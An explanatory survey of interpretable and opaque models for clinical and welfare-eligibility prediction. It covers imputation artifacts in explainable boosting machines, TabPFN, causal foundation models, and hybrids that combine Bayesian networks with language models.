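The usual alternative to a default branch is to fill in missing values before training. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examined the consequences with explainable boosting machines, a transparent alternative to Bayesian networks. The model has one curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds up these contributions. It can also include a few two-way interactions, shown as heat maps. The curves are built from small trees, so they can follow sharp jumps in the data.

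One curve showed the risk of death in intensive care by P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs get oxygen into the blood. Values around 1,000 are healthy and low values are dangerous, but the curve dipped sharply at 323. Doctors had skipped the test for 60% of patients, probably because their breathing seemed fine, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 323.6. The few patients with a measured ratio of about 323 therefore looked as safe as healthy ones. The error barely affected overall accuracy, so nobody would have found it by checking the AUC.

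More sophisticated imputation made the problem worse. A random forest and a nearest-neighbor method estimated the missing ratios from patients' other values. Both filled in low figures for patients whose ratios were probably near 1,000, which understated the risk for everyone with a ratio below about 800.

In a pneumonia data set, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, and none had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The model interpolated between the dangerously low and high rates, so it predicted an elevated risk for normal ones. Chen and colleagues corrected this by flattening the risk curve by hand to match the risk of patients with no recorded rate. An expert can make such an edit without retraining the model, much like changing one entry in a probability table, but this edit could not be tested on the data set because it had no recorded rates in that range.

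The curves can also show why values are missing. A model that predicted whether sodium was missing had an AUC of about 0.98, and its most important input was whether bilirubin was missing. Standard blood panels that include bilirubin always include sodium, but smaller panels measure sodium alone. A Bayesian network would represent this with an arrow between two "test ordered" variables.

An explainable boosting machine predicts a single outcome. It can give missing values a score of their own, but it has no model of how the inputs depend on one another, so it can't infer a missing value from the other inputs or infer the inputs from the outcome.

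### Predictors pretrained on random causal graphs

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller et al., 2025) describes TabPFN, a recent opaque predictor for tables. TabPFN is a neural network trained on about 100 million artificial data sets, which are generated from directed acyclic graphs, the kind of graph that Bayesian networks use. For each data set, a program draws a random graph, attaches random formulas to its arrows and passes random noise through it. The program then picks some variables as inputs and one as the outcome, and hides some of the outcome's values, which TabPFN learns to predict.

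The hospital gives TabPFN its whole table of past patients along with the new patient, and TabPFN makes a prediction without further training. In effect, it approximates an average over all the artificial worlds that could have produced the hospital's table, weighted by how plausible each one is. On benchmarks with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours.

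*TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a million rows and made Shapley values up to 120 times faster to compute. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, cut the cost of these explanations again in November 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Its latest model, TabPFN-3.5, was released in September. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) reports that the model ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on large tables and on tests that predict for new groups, such as an unseen hospital, or for later periods, but TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

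The advantage may be smaller on hospital data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reaches the conclusion in its title.

TabPFN-3.5 fills each gap with the column's average, as in the P/F example, but first records that the value was missing, so it can treat untested patients differently from those with average results. Inspection is much harder. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a second model to extract causal graphs from an earlier version's internal representations, and found the relevant information concentrated in the middle layers. A doctor still can't tell from this which arrows, if any, lie behind a particular prediction. Prior Labs also keeps the details of its strongest versions secret, so they are proprietary black boxes too.

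Training on causal graphs doesn't make TabPFN's answers causal, because its task is to predict outcomes in data where nobody has intervened. For a patient on the drug with a high result, its prediction should approach 27.3%, like the trees' predictions. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes pretrained models with a different task. The training program draws an artificial causal system and generates ordinary records from it. It then cuts the arrows into the treatment, sets the treatment and simulates the result. The model receives only the ordinary records and must predict the effect of the intervention.

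One such model, CausalPFN, trains only on systems in which the recorded inputs include every common cause of treatment and outcome. If the hospital didn't record severity, CausalPFN should give estimates close to the misleading 14.8% and 8.3%, and more records would only make it more confident in them. Do-PFN also trains on systems with hidden common causes, so that it can report more uncertainty when the records don't determine the answer.

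Stith and colleagues compared three of these models with established methods on data based on a well-known study of a job program. They report that the models did as well as or better than methods fitted to each problem. But the simulated outcomes depended only on recorded characteristics, so the test left out the hidden common causes that make such questions hard.

### Using a forest to design a simpler model

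An opaque model can also help build a transparent one, after which the opaque model is no longer needed. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) did this for the risk of a fall or related injury within a year, using the records of 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or older, of whom 8,489 had one. They trained a random survival forest, which predicts the time until an event, and computed its Shapley values. A program used these values to suggest which inputs to drop from a Cox model, which needed curves instead of straight lines, and which pairs interacted. A Cox model is a standard regression in which each factor multiplies the rate of events by a fixed amount.

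| Inputs available | Model | Concordance | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Ordinary Cox model | 0.715 | 73 |
| 59 | Cox model with the forest's suggestions | 0.719 | 70 |
| 409 | Ordinary Cox model | 0.713 | 423 |
| 409 | Cox model with the forest's suggestions | 0.722 | 129 |

Concordance resembles the AUC but also takes account of when events happen. The gain from 0.715 to 0.719 is unlikely to be due to chance (95% range of the difference 0.001 to 0.007), but it is too small to matter to most patients. The result with 409 inputs is more useful, because the suggestions removed more than two-thirds of the parameters and improved both concordance and calibration. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so the study doesn't show how well the model would work elsewhere.

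The Cox model makes the predictions, so nobody needs to explain the forest to a doctor. The same method could suggest arrows for a Bayesian network, though an expert would still have to decide what the link between the drug and death means, which the forest would have picked up.

### Adding a doctor's notes to a network

Bayesian networks can't read text. *Clinical Reasoning over Tabular Data and Text with Bayesian Networks* (Rabaey, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) combines them with neural networks, which can, to diagnose pneumonia. A general practitioner drew a network of the season, two diseases and five symptoms and filled in its probability tables. The researchers simulated 5,000 patients from it, had a language model write a consultation note for each, and deleted fever and pain from the patient table so that only the notes mentioned them.

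They tried two ways of adding the notes, both of which first turn the text into a list of 768 numbers. One treats the note as an effect of the patient's condition and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the numbers for each of the 32 combinations of diseases and symptoms. The other reverses the arrows and uses 12 small neural networks to predict the diseases and symptoms from the note. They compared these with a single neural network and a Bayesian network without text, and scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, as in the Swedish sepsis comparison.

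| Model | Season and three symptoms | With the note as well |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network without text | 0.09 | – |
| Single neural network | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Bayesian network, note as an effect | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Bayesian network, neural networks read the note | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian network given fever and pain directly | 0.83 | – |

The best hybrid beat the single neural network by a clear margin, and a doctor can see what it inferred about each symptom and how those inferences changed the diagnosis. How it reads the note remains opaque. This hybrid also can't sum over a missing note, so it receives an empty text instead, which works because a third of the training patients had no note. The weaker hybrid can leave the note out in the usual way.

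The test favored the networks because the researchers gave them the graph that had generated the data. The notes were also based directly on the listed symptoms, and real notes are messier.

### Fitting a network to a black box

Moreira and colleagues used a Bayesian network to explain a black box's predictions. Their program, LINDA-BN, makes 300 slightly altered copies of one patient's record and runs the black box on each. It then learns a network from the results by hill climbing and, if the network is large, shows only the Markov blanket of the prediction.

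The resulting graph looks like the hospital network but has a different meaning. The program alters each input independently, which erases the relationships between the inputs in real patients. An arrow therefore describes how the black box behaves near one patient, and we can't infer anything about illness from a missing arrow.

The program also labels each prediction by how much the copies agree. Moreira and colleagues tested this on neural networks for diabetes and breast cancer, and suggested that the labels could alert users to errors. In the diabetes training data, 87% of correct positive predictions and 91% of correct negative ones got the "high confidence" label, but so did 76% of the false positives and 74% of the false negatives. No prediction in either data set got the label for unreliable predictions. They didn't test whether the graphs helped anyone.

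### Putting a network between a language model and its user

Several recent designs use a language model for the words and a Bayesian model for the probabilities. In *MoBayes* (2026), the language model turns a patient's answers into findings and phrases the next question. A separate Bayesian module updates the diagnosis, picks the question that should reduce uncertainty the most, and decides when to stop or abstain. This makes the choice of questions easy to audit but may reduce accuracy. In Saley and colleagues' simulated consultations, letting the language model choose the questions usually worked better than using a rule like MoBayes's.

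*ANCHOR* (2026) gives the language model a larger role, having it propose the relevant factors, group them and supply the numbers for the Bayesian calculation. The paper reports better-calibrated probabilities and fewer cases in which the system gives no answer. It also warns that structure invented by the language model can carry over into the Bayesian model, and that answering more often can produce confident errors.

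Leonelli's "Glassbox" framework, proposed in June 2026, is the most ambitious of these designs, but it has not been built. Experts or legal authorities would specify a network in advance, for example one that encodes the conditions for a welfare benefit. A language model would read the applicant's file and propose a value for each variable. The network would check whether the values fit together, have the language model reread the file if they don't, and calculate the result. A second language model would put the result into words, and the applicant could challenge any step.

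Leonelli argues that the network should treat a language model's output as uncertain evidence, much as CHILD treats a telephone report. Suppose a language model reads the hospital's notes and flags 80% of severely ill patients and 10% of the others. A flag then raises the probability of severe illness from 20% to 67% and the risk of death to 24%. If the network treated the flag as proof of severe illness, the risk would be 34%. The calculation requires the 80% and 10% rates, which a language model's own confidence scores don't supply. According to Leonelli, finding a principled way to get such rates is an open problem.

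The paper illustrates the framework with an invented applicant. The file suggests unemployment but also hints at regular income, so the network prompts a second look at the income evidence. The final probabilities are 91% for unemployment, 97% for residency, 88% for sufficient contributions, 83% for having no income and 87% for eligibility. If the law requires all four conditions, the 87% is impossible, because the chance that all four hold can't exceed 83%, the chance of the least likely one.

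Leonelli also warns that a wrongly specified network would produce records that are consistent but wrong, and that officials might trust them more than a bare answer because they look auditable. Mistakes in reading the file are even harder to catch. If the language model regularly misses phrases that signal a condition, the network will reach wrong conclusions even though its arithmetic is correct, and the graph will not show the error.
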